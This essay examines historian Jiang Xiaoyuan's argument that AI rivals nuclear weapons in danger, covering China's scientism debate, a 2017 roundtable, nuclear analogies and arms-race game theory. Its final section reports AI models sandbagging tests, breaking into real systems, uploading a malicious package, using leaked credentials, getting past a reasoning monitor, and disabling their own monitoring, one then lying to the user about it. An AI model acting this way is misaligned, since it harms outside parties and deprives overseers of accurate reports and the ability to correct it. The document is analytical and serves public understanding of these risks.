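# Jiang Xiaoyuan's argument that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons

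## Who Jiang Xiaoyuan is and why he criticises scientism

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who specialises in the history of astronomy. In 2015 and 2017 he headed the university's School of History and Culture of Science. He argues that artificial intelligence threatens humanity, and that society should prevent the development of some technologies instead of regulating them once they are in use. He calls this stopping them at the source.

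He also works on science fiction. With Mu Yunqiu he translated an anthology of the short stories that the journal *Nature* publishes alongside its research. Liu Liyuan (2015) reports in *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will Intelligent Robots Surpass Humans?") that about ten of the stories concern AI, and that most of those end absurdly, with an undertone of worry. Jiang told Liu that Western science fiction writers have an unwritten arrangement with frontier researchers, in which the writers question the research and imagine the bad futures it might bring. He uses films and stories the same way when he talks about AI.

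Liu's article first ran in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao on 17 April 2015, and the journal *Science and Technology Review* reprinted it later that year in an issue for the World Robot Conference. In it, Jiang called AI and bioengineering "the two most dangerous things" humans are now doing. He returned to the subject on 8 July 2017 at a public roundtable organised by Wenhui Bao in Shanghai. The moderator recalled Jiang's earlier remark that humanity is playing with the two most dangerous fires, biotechnology and AI. The newspaper printed the discussion on 18 and 19 July.

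Taken literally, that ranking puts AI above nuclear weapons, which states also keep building, but Jiang left his listeners to draw that conclusion. He does not say outright in either text that AI is more dangerous than the bomb, although he compared the two in 2017. Both texts are journalism, one an article that quotes him among other experts and the other an edited record of a live debate, so they report his positions more fully than his reasons.

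### The 2017 Wenhui roundtable

The roundtable was part of the 112th session of Wenhui Bao's lecture series, and more than 300 people attended. Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, gave the opening lecture. Jiang then joined him on stage with the neuroscientist Lin Longnian of East China Normal University and the Fudan sociologist Yu Hai, who moderated. Wenhui Bao printed the debate as *人工智能* (2017), under a headline that set the two humanities scholars against the two natural scientists, and the speakers mostly divided that way.

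Two months earlier AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, had beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 at the board game Go. In his lecture, which Wenhui Bao (2017) printed a day after the debate, Wei argued against the excitement, saying that AI solved narrow problems one at a time and understood none of them. He was sure that a computer, though it could handle equations easily, would fail at an old schoolbook riddle put to it in words, which asks how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a cage if they have ten heads and thirty legs between them. He compared intelligence to an iceberg, with AI imitating the tenth above the water.

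Language models now solve such riddles easily, so that part of Wei's case for calm is outdated. Jiang had not disputed AI's limits at the time. In 2015 he told Liu that AI was still far from human ability, but added that nobody can know when a breakthrough will come. He disagreed with the scientists on stage about a question that predates AI, whether people should presume that new science is good.

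### Scientism and the Chinese dispute over it

In Chinese debate, that presumption is called scientism (科学主义), the belief that science gives the only real knowledge, is good in itself and can solve every problem. It is usually critics who use the word. In a paper submitted in November 2002, Chen traced how a term for the methods and attitudes typical of scientists became a reproach. Chen reduced what critics meant by it to a few claims, namely that science can reach everything in the world of phenomena, that its method can in principle solve every problem there, and that scientific knowledge ranks above all other kinds.

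*概论科学主义与反科学主义* (Xiao, 2002), a survey of scientism and its opponents, distinguishes between narrow and broad scientism. Narrow scientism is the belief that scientific method works everywhere, including in the study of society, and that its results are more objective than any others. Broad scientism adds the belief that, because science finds the truth, applying it will settle conflicts between people and nature, and even conflicts among people. A person can accept the narrow view and reject the broad one, for example by believing that physics is the best guide to how a reactor works but gives no assurance that building reactors will turn out well. Jiang criticises the broad view in his warnings about AI.

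Nancy Yu, in *Why Science Dominates China's Political Culture*, traces this belief in China from the 1860s, when Qing officials imported Western weapons but meant to keep a Confucian civilisation, to the May Fourth Movement of 1919, when radicals wanted science to replace Confucian moral authority as well. Yang, in *二十世紀初科學觀念的多重維度及其展開*, notes that one influential magazine of the period listed "scientific -ism" among its aims. The scholar Liang Qichao returned from Europe after the First World War and wrote that Europeans had dreamed of an all-powerful science and were now declaring it bankrupt. In the early 1920s the philosopher Carsun Chang argued that science could not decide how people should live, and the geologist Ding Wenjiang answered that minds and societies were also matter and could therefore be studied scientifically. After Mao's death, in Yu's account, the Communist Party based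 much of its claim to rule on technological achievement. Criticism of scientism in China therefore has political as well as philosophical implications.

The argument revived around 2002. Some of those involved, Xiao reports, held that a country where science was still so underdeveloped ought to promote scientism vigorously. They had in mind the previous two decades of enthusiasm for qigong masters and people with supposed paranormal powers, after which many educated Chinese saw public credulity as a more pressing danger than scientism. Liu Ming (2002), in *以科学理性澄清几对重要关系*, put this worry in theoretical terms, arguing that a society that borrows a foreign culture takes over its tools first, then its institutions, and its norms and values last. China had the tools, but it still had a long way to go before people used science as their basic measure of the true, the good and the beautiful. Until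 then, superstition and the worship of power and money would persist. On this view, it was too early to warn the Chinese public against relying too much on science.

Xiao, who sided with the critics, granted part of this. When science was one weak creed among many, he wrote, an exaggerated faith in it helped it to win independence and public support. Once science was established, he thought, the same faith did harm, because people used it to silence other kinds of thought and damaged the environment, confident that technology would repair the damage. In answer to the fear of superstition, he argued that scientism helps frauds, who present their wares as science because the public reveres science without understanding it. This is a good reply to worries about pseudoscience that borrows scientific language, but a weaker one to worries about fortune-tellers who don't claim to be scientific.

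Critics of scientism differed over how far to take their criticism. Liu Huajie, a philosopher at Peking University, concentrated on the idea that knowledge is always worth having and spreading. In *科学传播的三种模型与三个阶段* (2009), an essay on models of science communication, he gave counterexamples that few readers would contest, including methods for synthesising drugs, designing computer viruses and miniaturising atomic bombs. A year later, in *科学不是人*, he criticised the popular science writer Zhang Kaixun for claiming that science and technology are tools without value or responsibility and that people are entirely to blame for the consequences. Liu thought nobody could separate science from people so completely, and he blamed scientism for the fact that others seldom said so in public. By then the dispute had spread to popular science writing. Jiang Jinsong (2009), in *一群“松鼠”引发的论战*, found the same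 opposed views of science behind an online quarrel over a book's preface.

At the 2017 roundtable, Lin Longnian repeated Zhang's position almost unchanged. He said that science will always be a double-edged sword, but that the harm comes from those who use it and not from the scientists. Jiang cannot accept this and keep his proposal, because if all the harm lies in use, the sensible policy is to govern use, and there is no reason to stop anything at the source. His argument depends on at least some technologies being so dangerous in themselves that rules for users come too late.

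### Does science make philosophy redundant?

Jiang gave his own version of the criticism most clearly when answering an audience member who asked whether scientists and philosophers seek different kinds of truth. Lin replied that philosophy is speculation and science is practice. Early humans could only speculate, he said, but as experiment became possible, mathematics broke away from philosophy, followed by physics, chemistry, biology and psychology, and the scope of philosophy shrank as science expanded. He added that people can test a scientific result anywhere and get the same answer, whereas they can judge a speculation only by how many others believe it.

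Jiang said he believed the opposite and cited Stephen Hawking in support. According to Wenhui Bao's record of his answer, Jiang said that Hawking returned many fields to the philosophers late in life. In Jiang's account, Hawking saw in *The Grand Design* that science may be unable to supply the truth about the external world, and proposed what is known in English as model-dependent realism: people describe the world through pictures, or models, and have no access to it apart from them. Jiang added that humans have used many such pictures, that today's is not the last, and that all of them are equally legitimate in philosophy.

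Hawking is an awkward source for this argument. *The Grand Design*, which he wrote with the physicist Leonard Mlodinow, says on its first page that philosophy is dead and that scientists now lead the search for knowledge. Under model-dependent realism, two models have an equal claim only if both agree with observation, and a model that doesn't is rejected. Jiang is right that this doctrine is itself philosophy, which counts against Lin's picture of a steady retreat. But the doctrine doesn't support giving equal standing to every picture that humans have held.

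The exchange also bears less on AI than its place in the debate might suggest. Even if Lin is entirely right that only science finds out what is true, knowing how a machine works does not settle whether to build it. Jiang's argument needs only this distinction between what is true and what people should do, which he can draw without doubting physics. The stronger scepticism could even weaken his argument, because if no picture of the world has a better claim to truth than another, that includes the picture in which AI destroys humanity.

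Xiao's survey separates radical opponents of scientism, who deny that science reaches truth or want technology to halt or retreat, from constructive ones, who accept science as partial but real knowledge and deny only that its progress guarantees happiness. Jiang's remark about equal pictures is closer to the radical position. His practical demand is more limited, since he wants to stop only some technologies. He did, however, accept the label of technology pessimist on stage.

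### Danger as a dimension of judgement

Jiang told the roundtable that people used to regard science and technology as boundlessly good, but must now also recognise that they bring danger. He concluded directly from this that some technologies have to be stopped at the source. If people presume that a new technology is good, its critics must prove that it does harm, which they usually cannot do until the harm has happened. Taking danger into account from the beginning requires those who want to build the technology to justify it before they start.

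Jiang compared this to raising a tiger cub. People who raise one say that it is small and a long way from eating anybody. He asked whether it would not be more reasonable to think through the risks before deciding whether to keep a tiger.

Jiang put this point to Wei, who had shown a slide about the difficulty of assigning guilt when a driverless car causes an accident, and asked what he could do about it. Wei admitted that researchers still understood such harms poorly and said they would therefore keep developing the technology. He then described a scheme in which cars would look up the state of each traffic light on a website instead of reading it with a camera. Anyone who hacked the site could cause crashes, he said, but a designer who saw that nobody had tried the method would want to try it. Jiang thanked him for a very vivid answer, which helped Jiang's case because Wei was a working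 computer scientist describing his own profession's habits.

Wei supported some limits, suggesting a law like those on cloning that would halt development at the point where machines come to simulate human consciousness. Lin disagreed and expected countries to pour resources into conscious robots. He also gave humans and machines a 50% chance each of wiping out the other. Jiang asked why, in that case, anyone should develop such machines now. Lin's figure was an offhand remark and has no value as an estimate, but Jiang's reply shows how he shifts the burden of proof, since he did not have to defend a number of his own.

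Jiang made the same move in his 2015 comments. He answered the claim that a made thing can never outdo its maker by saying that no theorem proves it and that clever children outdo their parents all the time. This rebuts a bad argument for reassurance, but it does not show that the danger is likely, and a rule that builders must first prove their work harmless would have stopped most technologies in history. Other Chinese scholars with similar worries have asked for less. Wang (2020), in *人工智能风险研究*, argues that AI risk is hard to contain partly because of the idea that innovation should have no forbidden zones, but calls for a new field of research on the risk. Wang and Zhang, in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”*, agree with Jiang that people should not do everything that science makes possible, and propose assessment in advance and periodic review.

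A policy of stopping at the source therefore needs a test for which technologies to stop. Jiang offers one in his book *今天让科学做什么* ("What Should We Have Science Do Today"), new at the time of the roundtable, which sorts science and technology into four classes. He described two of them to the audience, both highly disputed: work that nobody needs to do, and work that people now cannot avoid. He put AI in the latter.

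That placement weakens his proposal in the case of AI, which he is best known for. Both classes of technology are disputed, and they differ only in whether the technology is necessary. On his account, AI is necessary because of what rivals do. Lin had objected that if China stopped, American and British scientists would continue, leaving China as backward and exposed to attack as it was a century ago. Jiang conceded that if China does not do it, others will. A technology can therefore go from unnecessary to unavoidable because a competitor has started work on it, even if its dangers have not changed. Stopping at the source remains possible for technologies that nobody is yet racing to build.

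For AI, Jiang could offer only advice about the attitude to take, which he drew from nuclear history. He said Americans were the keenest on military AI, much as they had once been on the atomic bomb. If China also developed military AI, he said, it should do so in the spirit of Two Bombs, One Satellite (两弹一星), the state programme of the 1950s to 1970s that gave the country nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite.

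## The comparison with nuclear weapons

No source found for this report contains a statement by Jiang that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, though he has written and spoken about AI for years and may have said so elsewhere. He ranks AI among the two most dangerous things, but this implies that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons only if the ranking covers everything people do. He may have been ranking only new research, and so left out nuclear weapons because they were invented long ago.

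Others have made the claim outright. In 2014 Elon Musk recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, so Musk was comparing existing bombs with AI that did not yet exist. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* attributes the same claim to a "devil camp" of pessimists.

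In 2017 Jiang instead used the atomic bomb as a precedent to explain how someone can think a technology is evil and still help build it.

### Einstein as a precedent

Jiang accepted Lin Longnian's objection that other countries would carry on if China stopped, and cited Einstein in response. According to Wenhui Bao's record, he said that Einstein had promoted the Manhattan Project by writing to President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany was researching an atomic bomb and would threaten the free world. Late in life, Einstein signed a declaration demanding a ban on the use of nuclear weapons. Jiang said that Einstein had by then recognised that the bomb was evil in itself and that he had promoted its development only because he had no choice.

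This account is broadly correct but oversimplified. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted most of the letter, which Einstein signed in August 1939. It told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might soon be possible and might lead to extremely powerful bombs. It asked for faster research, a secure supply of uranium and a link between the government and the physicists. It was cautious about Germany, noting that the country had stopped uranium sales from the Czech mines it had seized and that a German institute was repeating American experiments. Roosevelt set up a small committee in response. The Manhattan Project began only in 1942, and Einstein never worked on it because the US Army regarded him as a security risk.

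The declaration was the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Einstein signed in April 1955, a week before he died. Its main demand was that governments give up war. Bertrand Russell, who wrote it, thought a ban on hydrogen bombs would not survive the outbreak of war, because each side would rush to make them for fear that the other would do so first and win. He welcomed an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, but only as a first step. He thought it would reduce the fear of surprise attack if each side believed the other had carried it out sincerely. The document Jiang cited against the bomb therefore contains Lin's objection and a condition for overcoming it.

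Jiang's account of Einstein's regret is closer to the evidence. Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling in 1954 that signing the letter had been a great mistake, though the danger of a German bomb gave some justification. In 1947 he said he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail. They never came near a working weapon. Jiang left this out, although it was the story's best answer to Lin. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up, and he later signed the manifesto too. But his colleagues finished the bomb without him. People may start a race because of a mistaken belief about a rival, and correcting the belief may not stop it.

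A few minutes later Yu Hai, the moderator, also used the nuclear example, citing the Manhattan Project to illustrate the scientists' opposing view that a discovery is worth having if its gains exceed its harms.

### The military exception

Jiang wanted China to approach any military AI in the spirit of Two Bombs, One Satellite, but he did not explain what he meant by that. When China first tested an atomic bomb, in October 1964, its government said that American threats had forced it to build one, promised never to use it first and called for a world summit to ban such weapons. If Jiang meant this, he was recommending that China build military AI reluctantly while asking for a ban on it. Einstein had taken both positions on nuclear weapons, but over sixteen years rather than at the same time. The ban China asked for never came, and outside estimates now put its arsenal at more than 600 warheads.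 People in China also use the phrase to praise self-reliance and sacrifice for the nation, so some in the audience may have thought Jiang was calling for greater effort.

Jiang's exception for military AI is odd because many other people would ban that use first. In *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理*, Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues (2023) survey proposals for governing military AI, including a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, borrowing lessons from arms control, and setting norms for how the technology develops. They expect no single approach to prevail soon. A ban on such weapons would come close to stopping at the source, yet Jiang allows military AI because it is the use rivals are most eager to pursue.

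An American dispute in 2026 supports Jiang Xiaoyuan's view that limits on use come late. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University (2026), in *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government then told the relevant agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. A developer can refuse particular uses of a model it has already built, but a government can reject those limits and look for another supplier.

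### A race between two countries

Lin's objection has the form of a standard problem in game theory, though neither he nor Jiang put it that way, so this is a reconstruction with invented numbers. Two rival countries each decide whether to build a powerful AI. If AI is an ordinary weapon, each country would most like to be the only one with it. Its second choice is that neither has it, its third that both do, and its last that only the rival does. The first column of figures gives these outcomes scores from 4 down to 1. In the second column, both countries lose two points if either builds, and in the third, only a country that builds loses two points.

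| Outcome for one country | AI as an ordinary weapon | AI that harms everyone | AI that harms only its builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this country builds | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither builds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the rival builds | 1 | −1 | 1 |

With an ordinary weapon, a country gains a point by building whether its rival refrains (4 instead of 3) or builds (2 instead of 1). Both therefore build and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refrained. Jiang can therefore believe without contradiction that nobody should develop a technology and that China cannot avoid developing it, because the first belief concerns what both countries should do together and the second concerns what one can do alone. But stopping development at the source then requires somebody able to bind both countries, and Jiang did not say who that might be.

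Inspection alone would not help here, because a country that is certain its rival has refrained still gains by building. A treaty must also penalize building. If it takes two points from any builder, the result is the figures in the last column, where refraining is better whatever the rival does. If the countries face the same choice repeatedly, each can also threaten to stop refraining permanently once the other builds. With these numbers, the threat works if a country values each round at least half as much as the one before. It fails if the first to build wins permanently, as some people expect of superintelligence.

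The middle column represents AI that its makers cannot control, on the simplifying assumption that a second builder adds no further risk. Building alone is now worth 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a country that trusts its rival to refrain should refrain too. A country that expects its rival to build should still build, since it will suffer the harm anyway and building at least brings the benefits. A country should therefore refrain if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to refrain. Verification can be enough in this case, because neither side wants to cheat if it is confident that the other will refrain. This is close to Russell's condition that each side believe in the other's sincerity.

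Jiang therefore conceded more than he needed to. By granting Lin's point, he treated AI like the atomic bomb, as a weapon that mainly threatens those who don't have it. But his own warnings are about AI destroying the people who made it. If he is right, the possibility that others might build AI is no longer enough reason for China to build it. Lin, who had just said machines were as likely as not to wipe out humanity, also had little reason to treat AI as an ordinary weapon.

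Some Chinese experts do argue that building could harm the builder. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was published with the headline advice that it is better to be slow than sorry. But a shared fear is not enough unless each side expects the other to act on it. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025), a researcher at Tsinghua University, describes scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe nodding gravely as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned in Shanghai that AI might threaten human survival. Dong sees a paradox in this apparent consensus because conferences keep identifying shared risks without producing cooperation. The game has the same outcome if both governments accept the figures in the middle column but neither trusts the other.

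### In what sense could AI be more dangerous?

The best-known argument that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but Jiang did not use it at the roundtable. According to Fortune China (2023), Harari told a London festival in September 2023 that AI is the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself. He said that an atomic bomb cannot decide anything and that humans decided to bomb Hiroshima. Yu Hai had earlier rejected Harari's prediction that inorganic beings will bring organic humans to an end, because it assumes that machines will be conscious. Harari's argument about decisions doesn't depend on that assumption, since a program can select a target without being conscious.

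It does depend on people giving the program control of something dangerous. Harari has since emphasised this more. *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧* (数智奔流, 2026) summarises his conversation with the editor of *The Economist*, in which he said that the danger lies in people handing key decisions to AI for efficiency, competition and convenience, and that humans were still in control in 2026. This makes AI less of an exception among tools than his 2023 remark suggested.

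Researchers at King's College London have tested what language models do when they control nuclear weapons in simulated international crises. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, reports that the models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time, but argues that fear of this scenario distracts from more realistic threats. The simulations show how models behave in a game, and no government has to give them control of real nuclear weapons. If one did, AI and nuclear weapons would together cause any resulting disaster, so it would make little sense to ask which was more dangerous.

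AI is also harder to control than the bomb in some respects. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), scholars of international affairs at Jiang's university, set out the differences in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"). Bomb-makers need scarce uranium or plutonium and complex plants, which outsiders can monitor, while AI developers need algorithms, data and computing power, which spread more easily. Nuclear regulators know what the hazard is but may not know where it is, whereas neither AI regulators nor AI developers can foresee what the hazards will be.

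The contrast is weaker for the largest models, because developers train them on huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres too large to hide easily. Su and Jia themselves note that large language models turned computing power into a bottleneck. Unlike a warhead, however, a finished model is a set of files that anyone who has it can copy. At the roundtable, Jiang raised a further problem for inspectors when he suggested that a malicious AI might deliberately fail the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation, to avoid putting people on their guard.

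Su and Jia also stress that AI has uses throughout the economy, including customer service, programming and personalised teaching, while nuclear weapons serve only war and deterrence. These uses do not make AI more dangerous, but a country that gave it up would lose these civilian services as well as a weapon. Jiang compared only military AI with the bomb, so he left out this loss.

A stronger reason to fear AI more than nuclear weapons is that deterrence may not restrain it. Dong, in *Fears over AI dangers are hindering the chance*, attributes the peace among nuclear states since 1945 to their shared recognition of the danger. Nuclear states have fought each other in that time, as the Soviet Union and China did in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999, but none has used nuclear weapons against another. Deterrence requires an attacker that the victim can identify and that has something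 to lose. It could still restrain a government that used AI as a weapon, if the victim could trace the attack, but it offers no obvious way to restrain an AI that had escaped human control. According to Su and Jia, strategists also worry that AI could make nuclear retaliation less credible and so weaken existing deterrence.

When a journalist at the event asked Lin why he expected science to do more good than harm, he answered, according to Wenhui Bao, that humanity had invented weapons of mass destruction and had not died out. He also said that earlier extinctions had been caused by changes in the environment rather than by the species themselves. Neither point is reassuring. Humanity could have survived since 1945 even if the risk each year was substantial, and nobody could discuss the record if humanity had died out. Earlier extinctions are a poor guide because no earlier species could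 build weapons.

Jiang ranks AI above nuclear weapons because he argues that it might eventually destroy humanity. A nuclear war could kill billions, but some people would probably survive it. An AI that was both hostile and more capable than humans might leave no survivors. AI's worst case could therefore be more severe, but its likelihood is a separate question. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities and thousands remain in service, whereas human extinction by AI is a forecast. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not rank it higher.

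*Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, likens AI in its title to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. It warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's worst dangers. Jiang's tiger cub analogy also describes a gradual danger, and it suits his argument better than the comparison with the bomb does.

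### Su and Jia's objection to nuclear analogies

Su and Jia find two errors in the argument that, because AI resembles nuclear technology, it should be controlled the way states control nuclear technology. They do not deny that AI is risky. Their examples of people who argue this way include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who wrote on AI arms control in 2023; and the UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who called that year for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

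Su and Jia call the first the disruptive-technology error. AI and nuclear technology look alike because each stands out from the other technologies of its time, but that doesn't mean they work or spread in the same way. Su and Jia trace the error to a theory that national power goes to whichever country first masters the leading technology of the age. They reply that wide adoption also matters, since electrification took about fifty years to raise productivity. They think AI is more like solar power, which many people can develop and use independently, than nuclear power, which needs central control. Treating AI like nuclear weapons encourages governments to make research secret and to spend so much on AI that they may miss the next important technology.

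The second is the Cold War error of treating China and the United States as the two superpowers of a new nuclear age. Su and Jia argue that the Soviet Union and the United States traded little and competed for global dominance, while China and the United States depend on each other economically in a world with several centres of power. A treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty might also lead latecomers to rush ahead before the rules shut them out. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its models openly despite American export controls, as evidence that blockades fail. This is a good argument against trying to contain finished models, but it is less relevant to restricting the chips that developers need to train new ones.

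Much of this does not apply to Jiang's argument. He compares dangers and the moral position of those who build dangerous things, and at the roundtable he did not propose an inspectorate or treaty for AI like those for nuclear weapons. The first error does affect his concession to Lin, who assumed that a country that falls behind in the leading technology will be beaten. Jiang accepted this without asking whether the advantage from AI goes to the country that develops it first or the one that uses it most widely. His appeal to Two Bombs, One Satellite also invites the secrecy that Su and Jia fear.

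Their account of how AI spreads is a more serious problem for Jiang. If thousands of independent developers can advance the technology, it can't be stopped at a single source. The proposal is more plausible for the largest models, which still depend on a few companies and their chip supplies.

Both sides accept that nobody can foresee AI's risks, but they disagree about what to do. Su and Jia conclude that societies should learn to live with the uncertainty and avoid making policy out of fear. Jiang compares AI to a tiger cub and argues that not knowing how it will turn out is a reason to decide first whether to keep it. Su and Jia's advice is easier to accept than Jiang's if mistakes are small enough to correct, but not if one of them could be final. Su and Jia also suggest calming the public by comparing AI to technologies less alarming than the bomb, including biotechnology, which Jiang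 considers as dangerous as AI.

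## Fiction, conjecture and jobs, and what has happened since

Jiang's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons assumes that AI is dangerous. He gave his reasons for thinking so in 2015 and 2017. Most are conjectures, several taken from films. Only his argument about jobs concerned something economists could already measure.

### Can a machine surpass its makers?

Jiang argued that no theorem stops a creation from outdoing its maker, and he expected the change to be fast once it began. He told Liu that AI might take decades to reach human level, but that predictions for the next step, to superintelligence, ranged from two years to thirty. In his view, people might lose control at the first stage and would have none left at the second. He thought the film *Lucy*, whose heroine gains the use of more and more of her brain, illustrated the process.

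Two others quoted in the article doubted that AI would get so far. Li Jie, who directed a centre for intelligent maintenance at the University of Cincinnati, said that AI learned only within its program and improved only in the field its designers had chosen. He said that software does not think and that people have to write it. He believed that machines could replace knowledge but never inspiration, and that an AI might beat one person but could hardly beat the combined wisdom of a society. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student at Jiang's university with a background in computing, argued that human decisions combine knowledge with feeling and will. He expected that within thirty-odd years computers would master only knowledge, well enough to advise an ordinary person on savings accounts and shares.

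Wei Hui's riddle about the chickens and rabbits belongs with these replies. The cage holds ten animals with thirty legs, so c + r = 10 and 2c + 4r = 30, which gives five chickens and five rabbits. Wei's doubt was only about getting from the words to these equations. He gave the same explanation for a Chinese program's score of only 105 in that year's college entrance examination in mathematics. In the lecture that Wenhui Bao printed, he made a deeper version of the point, saying that a network trained on numbers that obey Pythagoras' theorem would learn to predict new ones but would get no closer to the theorem itself.

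By July 2025 AI systems could solve far harder problems stated in ordinary language. Experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, earning a gold-medal score. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language too. The organisers look for problems that no standard procedure solves, so the result also counts against Li's view that machines would never have anything like inspiration.

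The sceptics were therefore wrong about ability, but being able to prove theorems does not make a machine more likely to turn on people. Nor does it refute Chen's point about feeling and will. That point led Chen, unlike Li, to worry about the values an AI would form. He told Liu that human knowledge contains many conflicting values, and that nobody can control which of them an AI will form from it. Li's assurance that people write the software is also less comforting than it sounds, because developers write the procedure that trains a modern model, and the model's behaviour comes from the training.

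Jiang proposed a warning sign based on his experience with a board-game program that studied experts' games online. As the program improved, his winning rate fell below 20%. It rose to 70% after he found an old line of play from the Ming dynasty that was missing from the online databases. He said a programmer could fix this with a rule that made the program learn from any opponent who kept beating it, but he would find it frightening if a program ever produced such a rule by itself. AI agents now write and revise programs, including code for training other models, so this no longer sounds remote. However, a program that found a better way to learn from its defeats would still have only the goal of winning the game.

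### Intelligence without a body

Jiang recalled to Liu that Isaac Asimov's robots were limited because a human-sized body can hold only so much computing hardware, however small the parts. Jiang argued that the internet removes this limit, since a connected robot can use computers elsewhere. Liu gave the example of RoboEarth, a project in which four robots cared for patients in a mock hospital. One robot scanned a room and uploaded a map, which let another that had never seen the room find things in it.

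Jiang went further and argued that an AI does not need a robot body. In the film *Eagle Eye*, he said, an AI acts through cameras and networks, and in the series *Person of Interest*, one orders the products it needs and has them assembled. He imagined the internet itself becoming an AI that controlled thousands of computers.

He was right that the most capable AI would not run inside a robot's head. Today's leading models run on large numbers of chips in data centres, and agents built on them act through ordinary online accounts. In one of the 2026 incidents described below, a model needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free email service. But the internet as a whole has shown no sign of turning into a mind, and connecting machines does not give them a common purpose. People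 could also switch off the data centres, which Jiang's picture of an intelligence spread over the whole network leaves out.

### An AI that fails the test on purpose

Jiang's most original conjecture is that a hostile AI might fail the Turing test on purpose to avoid detection. He had already told Liu in 2015 that rebellious machines would agree among themselves never to pass it. He thought that by the time the signs were obvious, it might be too late.

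Observation can hardly refute the conjecture that a machine is hiding its ability. Suppose someone puts the chance of this at one in a hundred for a certain machine, which then fails the test. A machine without the ability would also have failed, so the estimate should stay at one in a hundred, however often the machine fails. For the same reason, its failures can't support the conjecture either.

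A machine that passes the Turing test is not following the literal version of Jiang's conspiracy, and GPT-4.5 has passed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had judges converse with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a human character, for the human 73% of the time.

A more general version remains plausible, in which an AI underperforms on any test that would lead people to restrict it. Researchers call this sandbagging. They can look for it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or by changing what the model is led to expect from a high score and checking whether its score changes. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it reach a long-term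 goal. The tests show that a model can fail on purpose and that testers can catch it, but not that GPT-5 had a scheme of its own, because the goals in its instructions strongly influenced how deceptively it behaved. If AI ability grows gradually, clumsy concealment should appear before the skilled kind that Jiang feared.

An AI can also do serious harm without hiding anything. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

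Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it was not. Anthropic's researchers reran the episode from various points with stronger hints that the targets were real, but the model's actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to recklessness and a bias towards reasoning that justified carrying on. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination with other models and no goal beyond the exercise. That finding does not cover a separate case, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after British government testers had deliberately given it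 internet access.

Recklessness can still escape notice. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A model with a persuasive but mistaken account of its situation can therefore get past its overseers without the secret pact that Jiang supposed machines would need. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers said that no outside observer would see its answers, which is closer to what Jiang had in mind.

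Two OpenAI cases from October 2026 come closer still. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent was told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and later treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Another removed a monitoring tool while moving a program, to match a reference version, and then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Whatever its cause, the denial kept the truth from the user. The behaviour is still poor evidence of hostility, since both agents were doing routine work and neither is known to have used the gap in monitoring for anything else.

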